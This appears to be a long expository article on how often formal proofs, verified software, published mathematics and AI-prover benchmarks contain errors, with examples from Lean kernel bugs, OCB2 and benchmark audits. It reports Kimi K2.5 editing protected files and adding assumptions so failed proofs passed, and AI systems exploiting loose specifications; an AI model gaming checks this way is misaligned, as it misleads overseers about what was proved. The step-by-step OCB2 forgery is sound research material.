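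The absence of memory faults is impressive, but it is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the theorems. Lean manages memory automatically and prevents most such faults even in code without proofs. The unverified archive code triggered the fault in the runtime but had no memory corruption of its own. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system. The round-trip theorem rules out a different kind of fault, in which data comes back changed. The post reports no faults of that kind, but the tools it names look mainly for crashes and memory errors.

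A fault in a proof checker could matter much more than one in a runtime, because it could undermine every proof the checker accepts. None of the serious tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. But in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two faults in its kernel, the core program that checks each step of a proof. Both allowed a malicious program to make Lean accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore of any statement.

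Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. To exploit it, the malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The fault didn't affect comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people one doesn't trust.

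The other fault got more attention because it came with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for instance, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof on 25 July, which he had produced with AI assistance and which Lean accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after that.

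This time comparator didn't help, and neither did nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda also accepted the disproof. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, explain that nanoda didn't have the kernel's fault but had an unrelated one, which somebody else had also reported and its developers had only just fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both faults.

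The checkers had independent faults, but that did not provide enough protection. Multiplying their error rates, as in the theory behind N-version programming, makes sense only if flawed proofs arrive more or less at random. Someone who wants a false proof accepted needs to find only one fault in each checker and can then write a proof that exploits both. A second checker makes this harder because there is another fault to find, but it offers much less protection than multiplying the error rates suggests.

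These faults mattered less for honest users than the headline about Collatz might suggest. The release notes describe both as exploitable by a malicious program, which nobody is likely to write by accident. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a forum post about a bet, anyone who reviewed the disproof could find the cheating, and so could Claude. One party to the bet expects that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems, and the other disputes this. The post also mentions that Kumar used the fault to publicise his company, which uses a rival, verified checker.

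Lean isn't unusual in having had such faults. Machine Logic notes that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Somebody can also produce a false proof without any fault in the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can evaluate a function by following its logical definition or by running compiled code, and the two methods gave different answers for one function that handles text. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, that the compiler is correct, so anybody who asked for the list would have been warned.

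### How much did the proofs help?

Both systematic studies found far fewer faults in the proved parts than elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that this is because a single mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, while a failure in proved code also requires a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that hides the first.

The evidence from CompCert is the stronger of the two, because Yang and colleagues could compare the same stage in different compilers. Csmith's design makes it especially good at finding middle-end bugs, and it found them in the other ten compilers but not in CompCert. The comparison is imperfect because CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which gives its developers fewer chances to make a mistake.

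The verified and unverified distributed systems are harder to compare, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing their bug counts. The verified systems were prototypes with few features and hardly any users, while the unverified ones were large products that many people relied on. The researchers also found the prototypes' bugs themselves, but counted the unverified systems' bugs from existing reports.

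Even taken at face value, the difference in protocol bugs (12 in the unverified systems, none in the verified ones) is weaker evidence than it appears. Eight of the 12 were in Cassandra, a database with 374,000 lines of code. LogCabin, the unverified system closest in size to the verified prototypes, had one. If prototypes like these also averaged one each, the chance of finding no protocol bugs in these three would be about 5% (e⁻³, assuming bugs occur independently). That would be reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the proofs helped.

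Developers also choose what to verify. They tend to choose parts with a clear mathematical description, such as a published protocol, and leave messier parts, such as disk and network handling, for later. Some of the difference between proved and unproved parts might therefore have existed without any proofs. But protocols and compiler optimisations are notoriously hard to get right, so the developers didn't just pick the easy parts.

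Derek Jones commented on the study in a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), arguing that a fair comparison would give other techniques the same resources as verification. A team that spent as much time on testing as the verifiers spent on proofs might also have removed most of its protocol bugs, though neither study tested this.

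The reports about lean-zip, SP1 and Lean can't fill the gap, since nobody chose these systems at random. People write about a bug in verified software because it's surprising, and they rarely write about a verified program that worked, so a collection of these reports makes verification look worse than it is. The reports are more useful for showing where to look for faults. Their findings on this match those of the systematic studies, which found most of the faults at the edges of what the proofs cover.

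How much a proof improves a system also depends on how many of the system's faults are in the part the proof covers. In the unverified distributed systems, protocols accounted for 12 of the 555 reported bugs, about 2%, while storage and management tools accounted for 390. A perfect proof of the protocols would have left nearly all of the reported bugs, though protocol bugs can be among the most damaging. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that people should try to verify the storage and management code too.

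## Errors in published mathematics

The proofs about CompCert, SP1 and lean-zip are formal, and a computer checked every step. Most published proofs are instead written in prose with symbols. The author leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, and the referees check as much as they have time for.

A proof assistant would reject an invalid step, so the wrong proofs published in good journals are a reason to use one, although people sometimes cite them as a reason to doubt formal methods. These errors are more relevant to specifications, which people have to check without a proof assistant's help.

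Some recent mathematics comes with formal proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with Lean code. The next month Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read.

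Three of OpenAI's papers have since been retracted, all over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. If they share a single error, this is only weak evidence that Lean made the difference, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code and the error had a better than even chance of falling in that group.

### How many papers contain errors?

Leslie Lamport claimed in a few talks that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised and corrected this to "incorrect proofs or theorems". His evidence came from George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who carefully read the papers he reviewed for *Mathematical Reviews*.

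| Bergman's reviews | Papers with an error | Papers with an incorrect result |
|---|---|---|
| First 51 | 17 (33%) | 8 |
| Next 33 | 11 (33%) | 3 |
| All 84 | 28 (33%) | 11 |

The middle row is the difference between Lamport's two counts. He counts an incorrect statement as an error only if the author believed it, which excludes typos, so he had to judge what each author believed. He is somewhat reassured that he counted the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times. However, one review was borderline the second time, and he classified it in the way that gave the same total.

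The sample has more serious limits. It comes from one reviewer and covers one field, mostly ring theory. Even if the 84 papers were a random sample of mathematics, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 24% to 44%. Bergman may also have missed some errors, which would make the true rate higher. The papers also aren't independent. Two of the first eight incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in the sample, and two of the papers without errors only corrected mistakes that Bergman had reported earlier. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but he has no data from them.

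Other mathematicians' guesses vary widely. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes a remark that Richard Hamming attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*. Boas thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Another mathematician in the essay put the share of seriously flawed papers at around 1%.

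Language models can check far more papers than Bergman could. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated checker on tens of thousands of papers from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post their work, often before any referee has seen it. The full text and the abstract that Rivin posted on the archive's website give different rates:

| Field | Flagged, according to the posted abstract | Flagged, according to the full text |
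|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 9.6% of 23,761 | 9.6% of 23,761 |
| Geometric topology | 6.5% of 13,209 | 3.6% of 446 |
| Category theory | 0% of 93 | 6.1% of 3,720 |
| Dynamical systems | not given | 11.4% of 20,666 |
| History and overview | not given | 13.6% of 403 |

The full text is also inconsistent. It gives the number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the counts in its table add up to about 49,000. It reports a 6.1% error rate for category theory, then discusses why the field has no errors. If the true rate were 6.1%, the chance of finding no errors in 93 papers would be about 0.3%, so either the checker or the choice of papers probably changed between the two counts.

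Rivin doesn't say how many of the flagged errors a person confirmed, and the available details aren't encouraging. The checker wrote its own proofs and compared them with those in the papers. The headline finding was that seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler contained errors. In four of them, the verdict was that both Euler and the checker were wrong. In another, Euler's argument was only incomplete.

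One of the counterexamples offered against Euler uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. The accompanying explanation describes the gaps between them as unbounded, but they alternate between 1 and 2. So Rivin's rates measure how often a program flagged a paper, which may be quite different from how often the paper was wrong.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5 checker to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or text that contradicts a table, in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average, and 54% of them were in the mathematics. The researchers checked all 316 flagged mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of these.

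Taken at face value, these figures imply 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers weren't typical, as each had at least one mistake that the checker considered potentially serious, and because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Some false alarms came from converting the papers into plain text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, so a correct formula looked wrong. In another the checker attached an "else" to the wrong "if" because the original had used only indentation to show which one it belonged to.

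The human reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. These shares are close to Lamport's third, but probably by coincidence, since Lamport counted only false statements in mathematics and a substantive mistake here can be a misreported dataset.

### Wrong proofs and false theorems

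A proof can be wrong even when the theorem is true. One of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked defined the size of a matrix by adding up the distances between its columns. To show that this was a norm (roughly, a sensible measure of size), the paper had to prove that the size of P + Q is at most the size of P plus the size of Q. The proof used "equals" where only "is at most" holds. Replacing "equals" with "is at most" corrects the step and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

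Another problem remains in the paper as Bianchi and colleagues paraphrase it. A norm can be zero only for the zero matrix, but the sum of distances is zero for every matrix whose columns are all the same. Neither the checker nor the human reviewer mentions this. The original paper may have dealt with it elsewhere.

In another paper the theorem itself was false. It was about a neural network that takes a graph, meaning a set of nodes with links between them, and computes a summary. The theorem claimed that two different graphs always get different summaries, as long as no stage of the computation gives the same output for two different inputs. The reviewer found a counterexample with two nodes and no links:

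- The nodes of one graph have the labels 0 and 2, and those of the other have 1 and 3.
- The network has one layer, which swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. It never merges two labels.
- The summary depends on all the labels from before and after the layer, but not on which came first.

The first graph yields 0 and 2, then 1 and 3. The second yields 1 and 3, then 0 and 2. Both collections contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 once each, so the summaries are the same.

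Of Bergman's 28 papers with errors, 11 (39%) had an incorrect result, or 13% of all 84 papers. Branwen suggests in his essay that false theorems are the rarer problem, and repeats a story from Gian-Carlo Rota about David Hilbert's collected papers. The editors found the papers full of errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years fixing them. She did so without major changes to any theorem, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

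Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists published theorems that turned out to be false or unproven. Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in 1961 that many people later used, and Amnon Neeman described a counterexample in 2002. Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem in 2007, eight years after it appeared in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. He had no counterexample and said only that nobody knew whether the theorem was true. Many flawed proofs leave the truth of their theorems unknown, at least for a while.

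Nobody knows the true ratio of wrong proofs to false theorems. A single counterexample exposes a false theorem, whereas a wrong proof of a true theorem is found only if somebody reads it closely. False theorems are therefore probably overrepresented among known errors. But people may also be too quick to assume that a theorem is true when its proof is wrong. For decades mathematicians published wrong proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be run backwards. The conjecture seemed true but hard to prove. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

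### What formalization turns up

Translating a paper into a formal language is a much stricter test than refereeing, because the translator has to write down every assumption and justify every step. In *Run Your Research* (2012), Casey Klein and colleagues built executable models of nine papers from a 2009 conference on programming languages and found mistakes in all nine. This is striking because researchers in that field work with formal notation every day, but a mistake in a paper does not necessarily make its theorems false.

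Formalization was slow to reveal serious errors in mathematical proofs. Chow (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, recalls that in 2014 there seemed to be no convincing examples, and that by 2020 he knew of two. There are many more now, partly because AI systems have made formalization much easier.

Joseph Tooby-Smith, a physicist at the University of Bath, used Lean to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of Higgs boson theory. The paper gave a condition meant to guarantee that the model is stable, but he found a case that meets the condition and isn't stable. According to *Наукові дослідження з фізики містять помилки*, a news report in the Ukrainian outlet Focus, the paper's authors agreed and planned a correction. Tooby-Smith thinks the error matters a great deal to the paper but is unlikely to cause trouble for later work that cites it. It was the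 first physics paper he had tested this way, and he suspects that many others have similar errors. One paper is too few to estimate a rate, though finding an error on the first try would be surprising if errors were very rare.

Sometimes formalizers find a gap rather than a false statement. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, that rational people who start with the same beliefs can't agree to disagree, is standard in economics courses. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that a system built by the company Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked his colleagues about the assumption. They thought it made sense and that Aumann would have known it.

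AI-written mathematics has similar problems. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes how he asked two AI systems to write an exposition of a theory, based on some classic papers. He passed the result to a team with a formalization tool, and within about a day they had an explicit counterexample to one of its claims.

The largest test so far is Axiom Math's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes, and the classification is a complete list of these simple groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to the encyclopedia article *Classification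 of finite simple groups*, Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but he had been misinformed about one case. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of 1,221 pages.

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. According to Bernstein, Axiom Math found counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. The most serious problem was with the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that a 1986 proof of it depends on a false assertion. The theorem is still true, and the classification stands. Axiom Math says that other proofs of the theorem remain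 valid, and it has also published a new one.

This is the company's account of its own product, and it looked for errors only where the classification required it. It's still good evidence that errors can be common while fatal ones are rare. Suppose each of 500 articles independently had a 1% chance of containing a mistake that destroyed the classification. The classification's chance of surviving would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. It did survive, so either such mistakes were much rarer, or mathematicians could repair or avoid them when they came up.

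As with verified software, successes get less attention than failures. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* describes an AI system that turned a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, and mentions no serious flaw. But even a successful formalization doesn't fully vindicate the original paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system may change the argument while translating it, so that Lean accepts a proof the paper doesn't contain.

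### The encryption mode OCB2

Errors in pure mathematics rarely affect anyone outside the field, but errors in cryptography can, because engineers choose encryption methods partly on the strength of published security proofs. One such method, OCB2, encrypts a message and attaches a tag, a short block of data that lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 with a security proof, and it became an ISO standard. In 2018, as Bernstein's list records, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out an error in the proof and presented practical attacks.

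OCB2 relies on a block cipher, which uses a secret key to scramble one block of 128 bits into another. E(x) denotes the scrambled version of block x. The attack works without breaking the cipher and needs only the operation ⊕, which compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Combining a block with itself gives all zeros, so x ⊕ y ⊕ y = x.

For each message, the sender picks a fresh number and scrambles it to get a secret block L. Sender and receiver use L to compute further secret blocks, called masks. The attack involves three of these masks, 2L, 4L and 6L. They are computed in a kind of arithmetic where 6L = 2L ⊕ 4L.

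Let n be the block that encodes the length of a full block. Suppose an attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message of two blocks, where the first is n and the second is any block M that the attacker knows. The encrypted blocks are

C₁ = E(n ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L
C₂ = M ⊕ E(n ⊕ 4L).

The attacker can now calculate M ⊕ C₂, which equals E(n ⊕ 4L). They send the receiver a forged message with the same fresh number, a single encrypted block C₁ ⊕ n, and the tag M ⊕ C₂. The receiver does the following:

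1. To decrypt a final block, the receiver combines it with E(n ⊕ 2L), which equals C₁ ⊕ 2L. This gives (C₁ ⊕ n) ⊕ (C₁ ⊕ 2L) = n ⊕ 2L.
2. To find the right tag for a one-block message, the receiver combines the decrypted block with 6L and scrambles the result. This gives E(n ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L) = E(n ⊕ 4L).
3. The attacker's tag is also E(n ⊕ 4L), so the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent.

The forgery works every time, after a single encrypted message.

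OCB2 applies a mask both before and after scrambling each block, as in the formula for C₁, except for the final block, where it applies the mask only before. The proof relied on a general result about combining these two methods, which holds only if no mask is used in both. But a forged message can end at a block that was followed by another in the original message, so the mask 2L gets used in both. Other researchers soon found that attackers could also recover the contents of messages, and ISO removed OCB2 from the standard.

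The security theorem for OCB2 was false, so a sound proof assistant would not have accepted any proof of it. Anyone applying the general result would first have had to prove that the masks meet its condition, and would have failed. This is therefore a good example of an error that a formal proof would have prevented, as long as the formal definition of security was right.

Years of use did not expose the error, because the software encrypted and decrypted correctly for everybody who used it honestly. A random first block would equal n with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, and in any case honest users don't forge messages. Bernstein lists a similar case, an encryption method called XCB, whose designers published a security proof in 2007. Two groups independently pointed out an error in the proof in 2024.

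### Why so many errors do little harm

Mathematicians usually have reasons besides its proof to believe a theorem. They have tried examples, or they know that a similar result holds. These reasons still apply if the proof is wrong, which probably explains why so many theorems turn out to be true even though their first proofs were wrong. Important results also tend to have more than one proof, as the Unbalanced Group Theorem did.

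People who build on a result sometimes notice an error in it, through the kind of social process that De Millo and his co-authors described. In their published errata for a newer proof of the classification, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) thank 18 readers by name for finding errors. This process can be slow, as it was with Roos's theorem, but the delay is usually acceptable in pure mathematics because an uncorrected false lemma in ring theory hurts nobody.

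An AI system that acts on a formal specification would have much less of this protection, partly because it would not have a charitable reader. Axiom Math counts "dropped hypotheses" among the minor problems in the published proofs. Strictly speaking, a theorem that lacks a necessary hypothesis is false. The omission is minor for specialists because they supply what is missing without thinking about it, as Kominers's colleagues did with Aumann's assumption, but a program that enforces a specification applies it exactly as written.

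Developers could instead ask a language model to read the specification charitably, and its reading might often be correct. But the system's behaviour would then depend on the model's interpretation, and the developers would lose the fixed meaning that was their reason for using a formal language.

Specifications also don't run into contradictions the way false theorems do. Roos's theorem conflicted with a mathematical fact, so somebody could eventually find the conflict. The specification "the output is in ascending order" contradicts nothing in mathematics. It is too weak only compared with what somebody wanted, so further proofs that rely on it will never expose the problem.

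If a flaw shows up in one situation in a million, the few hundred people who use a theorem may never encounter it, but a system that makes ten million decisions a day would encounter it about ten times a day. Frequent failures can be an advantage because people notice them and can fix the specification, provided that each failure does little harm and somebody is watching. Scale doesn't help with failures that ordinary use almost never produces but a search can find. The OCB2 attacker found one deliberately, and an AI system that searches for the easiest way to satisfy a specification could find one without any hostile intent.

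Developers can recover some of the tolerance for error that mathematicians have by first running the system where its mistakes are easy to undo, letting people overrule it, and revising the specification as errors come up. A specification error is then a bit like a wrong lemma that somebody corrects in the next edition, but only if people notice the resulting mistakes and can still reverse them.

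## Audits of formal statements written for AI provers and coders

Researchers compare AI provers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. A Lean benchmark typically consists of a few hundred theorem statements without proofs. The AI system supplies a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. Benchmarks for verified code work similarly, but the AI system gets a specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Nobody needs to read the proofs, so the statement is the main thing people still have to get right.

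People who give an AI system a formal statement to prove also have to stop the system from changing the statement. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes early test runs in which the language model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of a file that it was supposed to leave alone. Sometimes it added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, and some of its edits turned failures into apparent successes. Software can easily prevent this by comparing the file with the original and restoring the text, but that doesn't help if the original statement was wrong.

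Researchers call a formal statement a misformalization if it means something different from what the writer of the informal version intended. For a program, this is a specification error. Audits of benchmarks are probably the best evidence of how common such errors are, because auditors can compare hundreds of short formal statements with their English versions.

### Competition problems that became easier

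The miniF2F benchmark contains 488 problems from textbooks and mathematics competitions, each stated in English and in Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all of them by hand in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. They imagined an AI system entering a competition, where it would get credit only for solving the problem as set. They found that the English and Lean versions didn't match for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements.

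Most of the serious errors made a problem easier. Some Lean statements left out part of the question, some added a helpful assumption, and some covered only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers. The table shows how the corrections affected the results of Goedel-V2, the strongest of the five provers tested.

| Fault in the original Lean statement | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
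|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible to prove | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Simplified | 88 | 75 | 68 |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | 73 | 55 |

If no problem belongs to two of these groups, they make up 38% of the benchmark. The figure depends on how strictly one judges the formal statements. A competition problem from 1990 asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions, and the Lean version also assumes that no denominator is zero. Ospanov and colleagues count this as a simplification because the contestants weren't given the assumption, but most contestants would have taken it for granted. The excessively simplified problems are harder to excuse because their goals had changed significantly.

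The errors partly cancelled out, because impossible problems lowered a prover's score and simplified ones raised it. On the test half of the benchmark, Goedel-V2 solved 82.0% of the original problems and 74.2% of the corrected ones.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

Some misformalizations come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so its designers had to choose values for cases that mathematicians normally leave undefined. Subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of −1.

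Suppose somebody writes this in Lean about natural numbers a and b:

(a − b) + b = a.

With ordinary subtraction, (a − b) + b = a is always true. With natural numbers in Lean, it fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. The same convention can make a false claim true. For example, "a − b is never negative" is false for ordinary subtraction, but Lean can prove it immediately for natural numbers. Lean gives no warning in either case, since both statements are well formed.

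Ospanov and colleagues describe a subtler case. In one miniF2F problem, the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version used r to the power 1/3 for the cube root. Lean's library defines powers of negative numbers in a way that fits with the complex numbers, so (−8) to the power 1/3 is 1, not −2. The value r ≈ −143.6 then also meets the assumption, but it makes r³ + 1/r³ negative. The formal statement was therefore false, and the researchers proved this in Lean.

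Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, wrote programs that look for such traps and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks. For each subtraction of natural numbers, for example, a program tries to prove that the true result can't be negative, and issues a warning if it fails. The programs issued 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. In 398 cases they certified the fault, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

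Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 benchmark versions are of miniF2F, so the same fault can count several times. Many warnings are false alarms, because the statement excludes the bad case in a way the program doesn't detect. Half of the 398 certified faults come from one benchmark, ProverBench, which contained 199 uses of axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing one.

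In the largest benchmark, FormalMATH, the programs certified 141 faults among 5,560 problems, or at most 2.5%. This is far below the 38% for miniF2F, but a program can certify only that a statement is false, empty or unsound, and can't detect when a true and provable statement is about the wrong thing. One problem in the audit requires a proof of an inequality and the conditions under which the two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, and no automatic check of the Lean text would reveal that half the question is missing.

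### Half of a verified-code benchmark

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written Lean specification. An AI system first writes its own specification from the English description and has to prove it equivalent to the official one. It then writes a program and has to prove that the program meets the official specification.

Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on all the tasks. An agent that couldn't complete a proof could report that the specification was wrong and give its reasons. The researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 official specifications were faulty. They sent all their findings to the CLEVER team, which accepted every one.

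Five of the 80 specifications had two types of fault, so the counts below add up to 85.

| Type of fault | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Wrong meaning, such as the smallest prime instead of the largest | 21 |
| "And" confused with "if ... then" | 15 |
| Missing brackets | 12 |
| Missing condition | 8 |
| A claim about all inputs, including some that make it impossible to satisfy | 7 |
| A special case left out | 4 |
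| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 |
| Reading past the end of a list | 4 |
| Unnecessary or overly strict condition | 2 |
| Other problems with Lean's types or logic | 8 |

The table can't show how many specifications were too strict and how many too loose, because several of these faults can have either effect. One task involves the remainder on division by p, which makes sense only if p is positive. The specification should have required the right remainder whenever p is positive, but it required both that p be positive and that the remainder be right. No answer can satisfy this when p is 0, so no program can meet the specification.

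Missing brackets often made a specification too loose instead. In a task that involved swapping upper- and lower-case letters, a program could return its input unchanged and still meet the specification. Another specification had the same fault as the one for sorting and removing repeats, which a model satisfied by returning an empty list. In a third, a score could be negative, but Lean's subtraction turned every negative score into 0, so −1 and −3 counted as equal.

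These faults didn't prevent the agents from producing valid proofs. GPT-5.4 proved that programs met their specifications for 105 of the tasks, but for 33 of those the specification, or a definition it used, was faulty, so nearly a third of the proofs were about something other than what the English asked for. Those proofs don't show that the programs do what was intended, although the programs may still be right, since a correct program also meets a specification that is merely too loose.

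The agents noticed only about half of the faults while trying to prove programs correct. They found most of the others by comparing the official specification with one they had written themselves. Proof attempts can miss a specification that is too loose because it is easy to meet. Claude proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 tasks whose type of fault tends to make a specification too loose, but for only 21 of the other 64 faulty tasks.

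CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other, so two specifications that no program meets are equivalent whatever else they require. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. A machine-checked match with an official specification therefore doesn't guarantee that the new specification is good.

So many errors survived because earlier checks were limited. CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only four tasks, and one of those proofs was about a specification that the audit found faulty. Sosso and colleagues also mention earlier work that tested the specifications automatically and flagged only 18 of them. One task asks for a program that lists the numbers in a Collatz sequence, and proving that program correct would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture, which is still unproven.

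### Three places where errors enter

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. Of these statements, 1,642 are open problems, many of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper distinguishes three levels of misformalization, according to whether the error came from the translation, from something the source left unstated, or from the source itself.

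One translation error was in a definition meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1. The Lean version required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the polynomial's highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial meets the definition. The corrected version covers only the powers up to the highest one.

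**Unstated conventions.** A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green is about two sets, A and B, of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of A plus some member of B must be composite (a product of two smaller numbers). The Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. If N is 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The answer would then be no, for a reason unrelated to the intended problem. Mathematicians understand the question to be about large N, and the corrected version makes this explicit.

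**A source that was itself not as intended.** Erdős problem 728 uses factorials, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The published text asked, in effect, whether for any positive numbers ε and C there are whole numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both larger than εn,
- a + b is larger than n + C log n, and
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!.

The Lean version was faithful to this, but the question is too easy. If ε is less than 1, it can be solved by setting a = n and making b as large as necessary. Then a! × b! and n! × (a + b − n)! both equal n! × b!, so the first divides the second. The text had left out the condition that ε is small and an upper limit on a + b, which rules out simply choosing a very large b.

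Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations so far. Of these, 252 (87%) were translation errors, 23 came from unstated conventions, and 16 came from errors in the source. The true shares of the last two are probably higher, because anyone who knows Lean can find a translation error by comparing the Lean statement with its source, but finding an error in the source takes someone who knows the mathematics.

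The collection also gives some idea of how many errors remain after careful review. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, and outside experts audited the first set of problems before its release. A later audit of 100 randomly chosen statements, none of them open problems, still found 14 that were unfaithful. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 8% to 22%, and *Formal Conjectures* treats 14% as a lower bound because the audit may have missed some errors.

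A third of that sample (34 statements) were simple tests of definitions, and contributors had proved nearly all such tests in the collection. If none of the 34 was faulty, the error rate among the others was 21%. But most of the 14 errors were fairly harmless for a benchmark. Seven changed the meaning slightly without making the problem easier, four made the statement impossible to prove, and only three weakened the claim.

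### How well do AI systems write and judge formal statements?

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by an AI system. Published accuracy figures often come from another AI system that compares the original with the translation. An AI system judged about 97% of the Herald translator's output on the miniF2F benchmark to be correct, but when Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check the translations, the figure was about 66%. For Kimina's translator, the figures were 98% from the AI judge and 89% from the experts.

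The gap is partly due to the number of attempts considered. Each translator had 128 attempts at every problem. The experts looked only at the first translation that was valid Lean, while the AI judge apparently considered them all. When Kimina's translator had only one attempt per problem, the AI judge was stricter than the experts, accepting 59% of its translations on the test half, compared with the experts' 88%.

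One would expect this from a judge that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it has a 3% chance of wrongly accepting each bad translation, independently of the others. If all 128 attempts at a problem are bad, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. A judge can therefore be quite accurate on single translations and still be nearly useless for deciding whether any of 128 is right.

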